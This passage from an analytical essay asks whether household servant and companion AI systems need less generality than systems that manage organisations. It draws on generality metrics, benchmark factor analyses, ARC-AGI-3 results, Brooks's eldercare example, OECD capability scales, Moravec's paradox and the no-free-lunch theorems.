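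The example favors the servant by assuming that a household robot can do simple desk work as well as chores. A servant that could do only the physical half of the tasks, up to difficulty 3, would have a capability of 1.5 and a spread of 1.5. Its generality would be 0.67, three times the planner's, although each system can do exactly half the kinds of task and most people would call them equally narrow. Their scores differ because the metric measures spread in units of difficulty, and the planner fails at physical tasks that are far easier than the desk tasks it can do. The forecast is about how many kinds of task a system can do, which isn't quite what the metric measures. A system that could do nothing would also have a spread of zero, so the generality score means little without the capability score.

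The result also depends on how the testers rate the difficulty of chores relative to desk work. People find it easier to lay a table than to close a company's accounts. But suppose the testers rate difficulty by how often AI systems fail, and desk work then runs from 0 to 9 and physical work from 9 to 18. The planner can now do everything up to difficulty 9 and nothing beyond, so its spread is zero. The original servant can do the desk tasks from 0 to 3 and the physical tasks from 9 to 12, which gives it a capability of 6 and a spread of 6. The planner is now the more general system, although neither system has changed. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledge that much depends on the measure of difficulty, and they think a universal measure may be possible.

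### Capable systems that are not general

When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the metric to people, animals and computer programs, they found that generality often did not match capability. One test asked 48 people and 12 programs to complete series of letters. Two of the programs looked for arithmetic progressions, and they solved some difficult series with this pattern but missed simpler series with another. They scored well on capability but were less general than most of the people. Another test compared people with simple learning programs, and the programs were about as capable as the people but more general.

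Across 13 sets of results, the correlation between capability and normalised generality (a version of the score that runs from −1 to +1) ranged from −0.32 to 0.92, but nine of the 13 were between −0.2 and 0.2. The 0.92 came from a test of how well people, macaques and neural networks recognised distorted pictures, and according to the paper, the narrow range of difficulties may have caused it. Capability is therefore generally a poor guide to generality. Even if running a ministry is harder than running a household, the system doing it need not be more general.

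This evidence is limited because each test covers a single family of tasks, such as mazes, letter series or video games. A program that is general at letter series solves them reliably, but that doesn't show it can also do an unrelated task such as laundry. The experiments also measure what a system can already do rather than how it learns. According to the paper, testers could apply the metric to learning as well, but they would have to account for how much help each system gets and which skills depend on which others.

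### The general factor in AI benchmarks

Most research on generality compares many systems on many tests instead of scoring one system at a time. The method comes from psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single underlying quantity, *g* or general intelligence, to explain this. Researchers often estimate *g* with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test scores that captures the most variation between people. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that this combination, called the first principal component, typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in human test scores.

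Spearman's *g* describes a population, not a person. A large first component means that those who score higher than others on one test usually score higher on the rest. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that a population with a strong *g* can still contain a few extreme specialists.

Krakauer treated language models as the people and benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, as the mental tests. He collected scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks, though he could fill only 42% of the table. On the eight benchmarks with enough overlap, all 28 pairs correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.82. He then took four benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and coding, and calculated the first component separately for each period:

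| Period | Models | Variance in the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer thinks the general factor peaked when every laboratory was following the same recipe of larger models and more data, and weakened as they began to specialise. The fall to 64% is weak evidence for this because it is based on four models, too few for his significance test. A smaller fall, from 92% to 77%, has better support. It appears when he adds a fifth benchmark of PhD-level science questions and stops at September 2024, but each of the two periods has only seven models. No group he could test had a second component larger than chance would produce.

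Krakauer also argues that models trade some abilities off against others, because most of the remaining correlations between benchmarks are negative once he removes the first component. But the first component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so each model's five remainders add up to roughly zero. If the remainders vary by similar amounts on each benchmark, their correlations must average about −0.25 whether or not models make such trade-offs, and Krakauer reports an average of −0.24. The pattern among the remainders may still mean something, since the two hardest benchmarks stay positively correlated with each other, but the negative average doesn't show that models sacrifice one skill for another.

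*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) also found a strong general factor, in a much larger sample of 156 language models tested on ten benchmarks. The factor explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it, meaning that each was closely related to the factor.

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the research organisation Epoch AI analysed a more varied set of benchmarks, which included computer use and video as well as mathematics and code. The first component was smaller, accounting for about half of the variance. A second component, of borderline significance, was high for models that are good at carrying out tasks on a computer but worse at vision and advanced mathematics, and low for models with the opposite profile. The five models that scored highest on it were all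 versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness".

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers improve all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

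The forecast depends on which world we are in. In the deep world, a company that improved its housekeeping model would also make it better at accounting, whether or not anyone needed that. In the contingent world, someone would have to pay separately for the accounting ability, and the maker of a household robot probably wouldn't.

### Why the scores move together

A strong general factor can arise without any general ability. Krakauer notes that language models' scores may rise together because the models are trained on overlapping collections of internet text. Laboratories also know which benchmarks matter and train with them in mind. Newer models are better at almost everything, so a sample from 2019 to 2025 will show high correlations between almost any two tests. When Krakauer removed the time trend from his 19 models with complete scores, the first component's share of the variance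 fell from 90% to 77%. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own correlations between benchmarks, whose median is 0.73.

Another possible explanation for the dominant factor in such studies is model size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the factor appears to stand in for the number of parameters in each language model. When his statistical model treats size as a separate cause of ability, the dominant factor disappears. Psychologists have no parameter count to include when they test people, so nothing comparable happens in human testing.

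The choice of benchmarks matters at least as much. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts one study that found three factors in language models (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another that found only one, and attributes the difference partly to test sets that don't cover all the relevant abilities. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fit a single capability number to 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The number predicts most scores well, but they say their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning and are far from covering the full range of economically useful work. They add that splitting one benchmark into two similar ones would in effect double its weight.

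None of these test sets includes a physical task, so a model's score on the general factor can't show whether it could load a dishwasher. Adding that task to the tests would barely change the factor. All 156 language models would score zero, and because the analysis works from differences between scores, a test on which every model scores the same adds nothing. The models would look just as general as before, despite failing an entire category of work. In the same way, the planner looks general when testers count only desk tasks.

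Some models do badly even on tests that involve no physical action. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a search game in which a player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes already ruled out. On the hard version with pictures, people averaged 0.88 out of 1 from memory, while several models scored close to zero even with a full record of their earlier moves. Models did much better when they could read the game as text. GPT-5's score, for example, rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added text to the pictures. Still, average scores on the researchers' own tests correlated strongly (0.86) with average scores on standard benchmarks, so models that did better on one tended to do better on the other.

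### Learning an unfamiliar game

Benchmarks of this kind mostly measure what a model can already do. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, is designed to measure adaptability, which is closer to Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficient learning. Each game is played on a 64-by-64 grid without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by experiment. Later levels combine the rules in harder ways. According to *Schema* (2026), there are 25 public games and 110 that the organisers hold back.

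The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people who are new to the game. For each level that a system completes, it is:

score = (human actions / system's actions)²

The human figure is the "upper-median" count, so it represents a fairly good player. In an example from *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, a person completes a level in 10 actions and an AI system takes 100, so the system scores (10/100)², or 1%. A system that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that takes fewer than the person can score up to 115% for the level. Only actions in the game count, so a system can think for any length of time between moves without losing points, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes.

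The results depend heavily on the harness, the software that shows the game to the model, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize's Standard harness works the same way for every company's model and lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had these scores:

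| Harness | Reasoning effort | Score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Maximum | 62.7% | About $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter | High | 99.9% | $18,817 |

The first row comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and the second from TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. TNW adds that Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize says in a comment in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* that Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels.

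In the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to 62.7%, which is a very large gain. Many reports compare Sol's 7.8% with the 99.9% instead, which exaggerates the improvement because the 99.9% did not come from that harness. OpenAI had already objected to how ARC Prize tested Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a run in which Sol kept its earlier reasoning and summarised old material instead of losing it. In that run, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it avoids company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

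The standard score is better for comparing models, while the adapter score is better for estimating what a product could do if its maker gave it a good memory. The gap between the two scores also means that a system's adaptability depends on more than its model. If a shop agent and a household assistant were built on the same model, whichever system's software discarded its reasoning after every action would learn more slowly.

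A score near 100% does not mean Astra is generally as adaptable as a person. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) cautions that a system can match human efficiency without having formed the same concepts or revised its guesses in the same way. Price is also a problem. If the standard run covered all 55 games in the semi-private set, it cost roughly $470 a game, more than most households would pay to teach a robot a simple task such as putting away plates.

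The games also leave out much of what makes a new kitchen difficult for a robot. A player chooses from a fixed set of actions, but a robot has to control its grip and can break a plate while it is still learning. So Astra's score is fairly good evidence that a managing system could learn unfamiliar software quickly, but only weak evidence that a servant robot running on the same model could learn an unfamiliar home.

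## What serving, keeping company and managing each demand

The forecast's first premise is that serving people or keeping them company demands less generality than managing an organisation. It sounds right, because running a ministry is obviously a bigger job than running a household. But one job can be bigger than another in at least five ways:

- Breadth is the number of different kinds of task in the job.
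- Difficulty is how hard those tasks are.
- Length of plans is how far ahead the worker has to think.
- Reach is the number of people whom the work affects.
- Authority is what the worker may decide without asking anyone.

Of these, only breadth makes a system general. A program that calculates tax refunds may affect millions of people while doing a single task, whereas a village shopkeeper affects a few hundred people but buys stock, keeps accounts, mends shelves and listens to customers' troubles. Authority can also change without any change in ability, as when a minister lets a program approve grants that it used to only recommend.

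The other differences can still affect breadth indirectly. A ten-year plan will run into more kinds of surprise than a ten-minute one. Mistakes also do more harm when they affect a whole country, so a careful government would want a system that could cope with unusual situations.

### An eldercare worker and a hospital planner

In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test* (2018), the roboticist Rodney Brooks compares a servant's job with a planner's in unusual detail. He proposes the two jobs as a replacement for the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation.

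Brooks describes two jobs. In the first, a robot cares for an ageing man named Rodney in his own home for ten or twenty years. The job excludes companionship and covers only the physical help he needs to go on living there. In the second, a program without a body plans complicated workplaces. Its sample assignment is a hospital dialysis ward, where machines clean the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. Brooks asks the reader to assume that nobody has designed such a ward before.

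| | Eldercare worker | Dialysis ward planner |
|---|---|---|
| What it must perceive | Who is in the house, sometimes from a glimpse of clothing; whether the thing on the floor is a used tissue or a sock; whether Rodney is unsteady | Spoken requests; documents, spreadsheets, scanned images and films; the space available in the hospital |
| What it must know | Rodney's medical data and diet; the house; his relatives, friends and regular callers; its own battery, repairs and bills | The building; local transport; the patients' insurance; equipment, staffing, fire rules and safety certificates |
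| What it must infer about people | What Rodney means when he can't find a word; who in the family already knows what; when pushing him to do more is good for him | What will bore or frighten people in a waiting room; how patients, visitors and cleaners will move around; how often patients will be late |
| What it must do | Tidy, cook, reach high shelves, and help Rodney out of bed and in the bathroom | Lay out the ward, choose equipment, set staffing and opening hours, plan for missed appointments, and defend the design |

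Much of a robot eldercare worker's job is social, even if it doesn't provide companionship. If it notices that Rodney's pyjamas are wet and he asks it not to tell his children or his doctor, it has to decide whether his privacy outweighs his health. Brooks would expect a truly intelligent robot to explain how it weighed the two. The robot also has to change how it treats a grandchild as the child grows from a baby into a college graduate.

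The planner has no body but has to understand people who do. It has to know without being told that visitors get bored or need a snack. It also has to recognise which parts of its design matter most, and resist when the hospital tries to cut them to save money.

In a sequel, *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today*, Brooks lists seven abilities that AI lacked and discusses how most of them apply to the two jobs. Both systems would need human-like perception, common sense and the ability to imagine how ordinary situations unfold. The robot would have to work out what has gone wrong in the house, and the planner whether a crowd will block a corridor. Relating people's movements to maps is harder for the planner, because its ward doesn't exist yet. The jobs differ most clearly in handling objects. Robots had made very little progress with floppy materials or with putting people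 to bed, and Brooks calls this "alright" for the planner but a big problem for the eldercare worker. Some of his claims about AI's limits, such as its inability to read computer code, are now out of date, but his account of what the jobs involve still applies.

Brooks concludes that both jobs are complex and require a lot of subtlety. He believes the same of most human occupations, and says he could just as well have chosen others. If he is right, the first premise is false, because a servant and a manager would both need roughly human-level general competence.

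Brooks partly builds this conclusion into his examples. He requires each system to be as good as one could expect a person to be, and he makes the dialysis ward the first in history so that the planner can't learn from thousands of others. A hospital that wanted an ordinary dialysis ward could use a much less general system to adapt existing plans. A commenter on the essay objected that people often do badly at their first attempt at something new, so a planner that got it right the first time would be superintelligent. The eldercare example needs no such assumption, because caring for an ordinary frail man in an ordinary house is already a broad job. The two examples are therefore better evidence that serving can demand generality than that managing always does.

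### The three jobs on the OECD's scales

In 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published its AI Capability Indicators, nine scales that each run from level 1 to level 5, with example tasks for each level. The OECD uses the scales to rate AI systems, but they can also describe what a job requires.

The ratings below are the author's, not the OECD's. They apply to the eldercare worker from Brooks's essay, a companion that only talks, and a system that runs a public body with little supervision. A dash means the job doesn't need the ability.

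| Scale | Eldercare worker | Talking companion | Managing system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Problem solving | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 4 | – | 2 |
| Manipulation | 5 | – | – |
| Robotic intelligence | 5 | – | – |

Some of these ratings follow directly from the OECD's examples. On the knowledge scale, the OECD puts household tasks and supporting the elderly at level 4 and public policy decisions at level 5, which fits the first premise. On the manipulation scale, it puts unloading a dishwasher at level 4 and helping to dress a person at level 5. It puts home-assistance robots for people with disabilities at level 5 for robotic intelligence, which covers acting independently in the physical world.

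Other ratings are more debatable. The companion gets a 4 for problem solving, but the OECD mentions forming long-term relationships at level 5, so a 5 would also be defensible. The OECD's examples can also be odd. For metacognition, the ability to judge one's own knowledge and reasoning, the level 1 example is a robot that adapts a soup recipe for lactose-intolerant guests and cooks the soup. The level 5 example is an assistant that has to find a computer file with a name like "eclipse" and email it to someone.

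By these ratings, the eldercare worker's job is broader, since it requires at least level 4 on eight of the nine scales, compared with six for the managing system. The managing system's job is harder in the abilities it requires, with a higher level than the eldercare worker's on five scales. The eldercare worker's lead in breadth depends on the choice of scales, because three of the nine are largely physical and robotic intelligence overlaps with the rest. Without the robotic intelligence scale, the eldercare worker still needs level 4 or above on seven of eight.

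The companion's ratings are closer to the manager's than to the servant's. On each of the six scales that don't involve seeing or moving, the companion and the manager differ by at most one level. A forecast that groups companions with servants therefore combines two jobs with quite different demands.

### Why work that people find easy can be hard for machines

When the worker is a machine, Moravec's paradox, which LeCun used to argue that human intelligence is specialised, is a reason to distrust the usual ranking of jobs by how hard people find them. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility.

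Impressive feats can mislead people about how well a robot handles everyday tasks. Fortune (2025) reported warnings at a conference that robots able to do a backflip may still struggle with stairs or picking up a glass of water. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes folding a single towel as one of the trickiest tasks robots have faced.

Moravec's explanation is evolutionary:

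1. Natural selection has been improving perception and movement for up to a billion years, but abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old.
2. The old skills are therefore highly refined, and people use them with little conscious effort.
3. Abstract thought feels difficult because people are not yet good at it, and not because it is difficult in itself.

If this is right, pay and status are poor guides to what a job demands of a machine. A cleaner's wages are low partly because so many people can do the work. Nearly everyone grows up with working hands, good eyesight and years of practice in moving around cluttered rooms. Accountants earn more because their skills are scarcer. But a robot's designers have to build the cleaner's abilities from scratch.

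Arvind Narayanan's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) argues that nobody has tested the paradox. Testing it would require sampling from all tasks and comparing how hard each is for people and for AI. Researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring how bright a picture is, and tasks that seem hopeless for both, such as predicting stock prices. They concentrate on tasks that are hard for only one of the two, so the pattern they see may come from their choice of problems.

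Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. Early reasoning programs worked only where someone could state all the rules, as in chess. Reasoning about law or science needs common sense, which machines supposedly find hard. He suspects that abstract reasoning is not a separate skill that a machine could learn without the older abilities it depends on. He also notes that people cited computer vision as an example of the paradox until around 2012, when machines became dramatically better at recognising objects. Robotics could have a similar breakthrough.

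Narayanan's objection about selection is a good reason not to treat the paradox as a law. But the ranking of servants below managers is open to doubt as long as difficulty for people is an unreliable guide to difficulty for machines, and he agrees that nobody has a reliable guide. His essay does count against the opposite mistake of concluding that managing must be easy for AI. He thinks many researchers expect AI to be superhuman at operating a company or running a government because they generalise from its success at chess and other closed problems.

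In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) defends a revised version of the evolutionary explanation. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, far too many for the genome to specify one by one, so evolution can't have directly encoded a finished skill such as walking. It can only have improved the brain's general design, its way of learning and the body that supports it. Erdil expects a skill to be hard for machines if it is old and also greatly affected survival and reproduction. Basic communication is old but brought little advantage to an animal whose companions were bad at it, which may be why computers can exchange far more information than people can.

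Erdil uses variation between people as a rough clue to how much evolution has optimized a skill. When evolution has strongly optimized a skill, nearly everyone is similarly good at it, so it looks easy. Senior managers vary enormously in ability, which suggests to Erdil that evolution has done little to optimize management skill, and that AI may take over substantial parts of management before it can replace plumbers or car mechanics. He expects people to keep the management positions for social and legal reasons, and he warns that good training data for management is scarce. He calls this picture speculative, and the clue is weak for management because a chief executive's results also depend on luck and the market.

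A simpler explanation is that robots lack data. According to Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), language models can learn from everything people have written, but nobody posts instructions for moving an arm to clean a greasy pan. The company, which makes models for controlling robots, tested its own on chores that the roboticist Benjie Holson had proposed as a challenge, such as spreading peanut butter and turning a sock inside out. It had already trained the model on many other robot tasks, and it added less than nine hours of data for most of the new ones. The robots succeeded 52% of the time on average, while a comparison model without the earlier robot training never succeeded. These are a company's claims about its own product, but they suggest that some chores were hard because robots lacked data, not because robots can't match skills that people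 evolved.

### Making coffee in a strange kitchen

A task can be hard without being broad, so Moravec's paradox alone doesn't show that a servant needs generality. A robot could fold towels very well and be unable to do anything else. Housework requires breadth mainly because homes differ and nobody sets them up for the robot.

This is the idea behind the coffee test. Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting* describes an attempt to find tasks that a general intelligence could do but no hand-coded narrow program could. One proposal was the "Wozniak Test", named after Wozniak's remark that no robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. The robot starts outside a typical house or flat and first has to find a doorbell or knocker, or just knock. The proposer considered the test a *pons asinorum*, an early hurdle that exposes the unprepared, so passing it would not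 prove that a machine could do everything. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* treats the test as a special case of Nilsson's proposal to test machines on the jobs people do for a living.

Making coffee can also be a narrow task. In *The age of household robots might finally be here*, Jacobs describes a robot called Memo making espresso in a kitchen in Mountain View. It fills the filter with ground coffee, presses the coffee down, locks the filter into the machine, places a cup and starts brewing. A robot could learn this sequence for one machine and be unable to do anything else. In a stranger's house, the coffee maker might take capsules, the cups might be behind a stiff cupboard door, and there might be no coffee left. The robot would have to search, work out how to use an unfamiliar machine, ask questions and improvise.

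Brooks makes a similar point with flat-pack furniture. A person would call assembling it one chore, but he counts nine steps for a robot, including noticing the delivery, opening the boxes without damaging the parts, understanding the instructions, finding a hammer and holding several pieces at once.

Holson sees the same difficulty in the results of his challenge. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* reports that a Physical Intelligence robot completed 11 of the 15 tasks within months. Holson told the magazine that this was much faster than he expected, but that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make the robot fail. He added that each step towards generalisation seems to take about ten times as much data.

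A more recent robot has worked in an unfamiliar kitchen. Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* reports that researchers at Stanford and Caltech connected GPT-6 Astra to a humanoid robot, which explored a laboratory kitchen, threw away spoiled milk and fetched someone's pills from a drawer. The researchers have shown only these two tasks in one kitchen, and neither was making coffee. Still, they chose a general model to do the planning, which is some evidence that a robot needs one to work in an unfamiliar kitchen.

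### Four hard cases

A dishwasher and a housekeeper both clean plates, but the dishwasher can be narrow because people do the awkward parts, such as scraping off the food and loading the pans. Its limits also make it safe. Brooks notes that it can't wander into the living room and pour its water on the floor, whereas a robot that can walk and carry water needs enough sense not to do so. The OECD's robotic intelligence scale puts robotic vacuum cleaners at level 1 and home-assistance robots for people with disabilities at level 5, so servant robots cover the entire scale.

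Setting interest rates can be equally narrow, although it affects everyone in a country. In 1993 the economist John Taylor proposed a formula for the interest rate that a central bank should set:

interest rate = 2 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

All the quantities are percentages, and the output gap is how far the economy's production is above or below its normal level. If inflation is 4% and production is 1% above normal, the interest rate is 2 + 4 + 1 + 0.5 = 7.5%. A pocket calculator could apply this rule, and a government could make it law. The rule would then have more authority than almost any person in the country, but it would be no more general. Central bankers consult such formulas without following them strictly, partly because two inputs can't capture a banking panic or a pandemic. Responding to those takes a much more general system, but many organisations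 would save money by automating only the formula.

A companion that only talks still has to cover nearly every subject, because its owner may ask about a pension, a rash, a poem and a quarrel with a daughter in one evening. It often needs only a low level of skill in each, since, like a friend, it can say when it doesn't know the pension rules. In Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' terms, such a companion could be very general without being very capable. It needs more capability if its owner relies on what it says about the rash.

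People can also find company in something much simpler. Brooks describes Kismet, a robot head that Cynthia Breazeal built in the 1990s. It understood no English and spoke only nonsense words, but it responded to tone of voice, made eye contact and took turns. A man who didn't know it couldn't understand him held a fairly coherent conversation with it and showed it his watch. If keeping company means only holding someone's attention, a narrow system may be enough.

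A chief executive who delegates every specialist task may also need less breadth than the job title suggests. A fairly narrow program could do this work if it only had to send legal problems to the lawyers and design problems to the engineers, then read their summaries and approve what they recommend. But sometimes the lawyers and engineers will disagree, or all of them will overlook something. The executive then has to understand enough of each subject to judge the advice, though not enough to do the specialists' work.

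Servants can delegate too. Brooks says an eldercare robot should at least know which specialist to call when the toilet stops flushing. But delegation helps an executive more, because most of an executive's work consists of information and decisions that can be sent as messages. Eldercare also requires someone to be physically present, for example when the person being cared for loses their balance in the bathroom.

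| Case | Breadth | Difficulty | Length of plans | People affected | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dishwasher | One task | Low | One wash | One household | None |
| Housekeeper | Wide | High for a machine | Days to years | One household | Small |
| Interest-rate formula | One calculation | Low | One decision at a time | A whole country | Very large, if the law enforces it |
| Talking companion | Very wide | Often low | Potentially years | Usually one person | None |
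| Delegating chief executive | Narrow if only passing work on, wide if judging it | High when advisers disagree | Years | Thousands | Large |

### Where the first premise holds

Whether serving or keeping company takes less generality than managing depends on which versions of the jobs a forecaster compares. A single-function manager applies one rule or makes one type of decision, while an open-ended manager has to deal with whatever happens to the organisation, including problems nobody anticipated.

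| Job | Compared with a single-function manager | Compared with an open-ended manager |
|---|---|---|
| Machine for one chore | Little difference | Premise holds |
| Housekeeper or eldercare worker | Premise fails | Premise holds if only mental tasks count, and is doubtful otherwise |
| Companion with a few simple responses | Little difference | Premise holds |
| Companion for any subject | Premise fails | Premise is weak, because the breadth is similar and the main difference is difficulty |

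A servant or companion robot is most likely to be less general than a system that manages a firm or government when the robot's job is deliberately limited and the manager's is not. Many people probably imagine this kind of comparison, such as a robot vacuum cleaner with a cabinet minister.

The hardest comparison is between a full housekeeper and an open-ended manager. The manager deals with more subjects and may have to reason about them at a higher level, while the housekeeper needs much of the same social understanding as well as sight, touch and movement. Anyone who ranks the housekeeper as less general has to explain why the ability to handle a frail person safely counts for less than the ability to manage a budget.

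## Why a specialist might beat a generalist, and when it should not

The forecast's second premise is that developers will make each AI system no more general than its job demands. They would have a good reason to do this if extra abilities made a system worse at its main job. A company that makes housekeeping robots would then leave out accounting even if adding it cost nothing. Several theoretical arguments suggest that extra abilities do have this effect, and Goldfeder and colleagues use most of them to argue for specialised AI.

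### The no-free-lunch theorem

Their main argument goes roughly like this:

1. No learning method works best on every problem.
2. So a method can do well on a problem only by making assumptions that fit it.
3. A system built for one task can make assumptions that fit that task closely, and can spend all its capacity on it.
4. So a specialist will typically beat a generalist at the specialist's own task.

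The first step comes from the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert proved for machine learning in 1996 and, with William Macready, for optimisation in 1997. The machine-learning version concerns a learner that has seen the correct answers for some inputs and has to guess the rest. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives a simple counting proof. If there are *n* possible inputs with *k* possible answers each, and the learner has seen the answers for *m* inputs, then exactly k^(n−m) rules fit what it has seen. When the answers are yes or no, half of those rules give "yes" for any particular unseen input and half give "no". So, averaged over all possible rules with equal weight, every learner gets exactly 50% of unseen inputs right.

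Suppose a robot has to learn which clothes to wash. It can tell whether each item is dirty and whether it is in the kitchen or the bedroom. That makes four possible inputs and 2^4 = 16 possible rules. The owner shows the robot that dirty clothes in the kitchen need washing and clean clothes there don't, but says nothing about the bedroom. Four rules fit this evidence.

A sensible learner assumes that the bedroom works like the kitchen, while a perverse learner assumes that the bedroom works the opposite way, so it washes clean clothes and leaves dirty ones unwashed.

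| True rule for the bedroom | Sensible learner's mistakes | Perverse learner's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Wash only dirty clothes | 0 | 2 |
| Wash everything | 1 | 1 |
| Wash nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Wash only clean clothes | 2 | 0 |
| **Average** | **1 out of 2** | **1 out of 2** |

The owner could have given three other pairs of answers for the kitchen. Each pair also fits four rules and leads to the same averages, so the two learners tie over all 16 rules.

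### Real tasks are not drawn at random

The tie depends on treating the rules "wash only clean clothes" and "wash only dirty clothes" as equally likely. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) identifies this as the flaw in using the theorem to argue that general-purpose algorithms can't exist. Giving every rule the same weight means assuming that training data are no evidence about unseen cases. If that were true, neither specialists nor generalists could learn anything.

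The tie disappears with more realistic weights. Suppose 70% of households wash only the dirty clothes in the bedroom, and each of the other three rules applies in 10% of them. The sensible learner makes 0.4 mistakes on average and is right 80% of the time, compared with 20% for the perverse learner.

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that real problems from very different subjects share a lot of structure, and that neural networks suit this structure well. In particular, short programs can describe the patterns in these problems, so a learner that prefers simple rules can do well on many subjects without being designed for each one. Legg and Hutter used the same measure of complexity, the length of the shortest program, to weight environments.

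The recent history of AI fits this view. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) describes how researchers used to build a different network for each type of data, such as images, sequences or tables, and often cited the no-free-lunch theorems as a reason. They now use one design, the transformer, for nearly everything. Even a language model trained only to continue text could forecast series of numbers about as well as models built for forecasting.

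In versions of the theorem that concern the worst case instead of the average, any learner can fail if it has seen too small a share of the possible inputs. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) shows that this no longer holds in its original form if the inputs are known to be concentrated on a few possibilities. For example, a robot's camera could record an astronomical number of different pictures of a kitchen. But if nearly all the pictures it takes come from a few thousand types of scene, the amount of training data the robot needs depends on that smaller number.

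The theorem does limit claims about generality. As *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues, a system can be a general learner only relative to some choice of tasks, so anyone who calls a robot general has to say which tasks they mean. But the theorem doesn't show that specialists outperform generalists, since over all possible rules they do no better. A specialist gains an advantage only if the assumptions that help with its own task hurt on other tasks, or if learning other tasks uses up capacity it needs.

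Capacity is also why Goldfeder and colleagues reject universal intelligence as a goal, since finite energy divided among infinitely many tasks leaves almost none for each. This objection is much weaker against a robot that has to do a hundred chores, because the chores overlap. Suppose each chore takes 10 units of training on its own, and 8 of those units are for seeing and moving, which are the same for every chore. A hundred specialists would need 1,000 units in total, while one generalist would need 8 + (100 × 2) = 208.

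### When two tasks conflict

Training on one task can improve performance on another (positive transfer) or harm it (negative transfer). Goldfeder and colleagues cite negative transfer as a reason to specialise, because tasks can compete for space in a model or need opposite changes to it.

A model learns through many small changes to its parameters. The gradient measures how fast the error rises as each parameter increases, and training moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the error. Two tasks conflict when their gradients point in largely opposite directions.

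Imagine a robot with only two parameters. One, *a*, adjusts its grip, with positive values for a firmer grip and negative values for a gentler one. The other, *b*, corrects a misaligned camera. To carry a heavy pan, the robot needs *a* = 2 and *b* = 1. To carry an egg, it needs *a* = −2 and *b* = 1. Its errors are:

- Pan error = (a − 2)² + (b − 1)²
- Egg error = (a + 2)² + (b − 1)²

If both parameters start at zero, the gradient is (−4, −2) for the pan and (4, −2) for the egg. Both tasks therefore move the camera parameter in the same direction, but they move the grip parameter in opposite directions. The table shows the results when each training step changes the parameters by a tenth of the gradient.

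| Training | *a* | *b* | Pan error | Egg error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| One step on pans | 0.4 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| Pans only, until finished | 2 | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| Both tasks equally, until finished | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Practice with pans makes the robot worse with eggs, an effect called negative transfer. Training on both tasks leaves it with a medium grip that suits neither. The camera correction learned from pans helps with eggs, but the harm from the grip outweighs that benefit.

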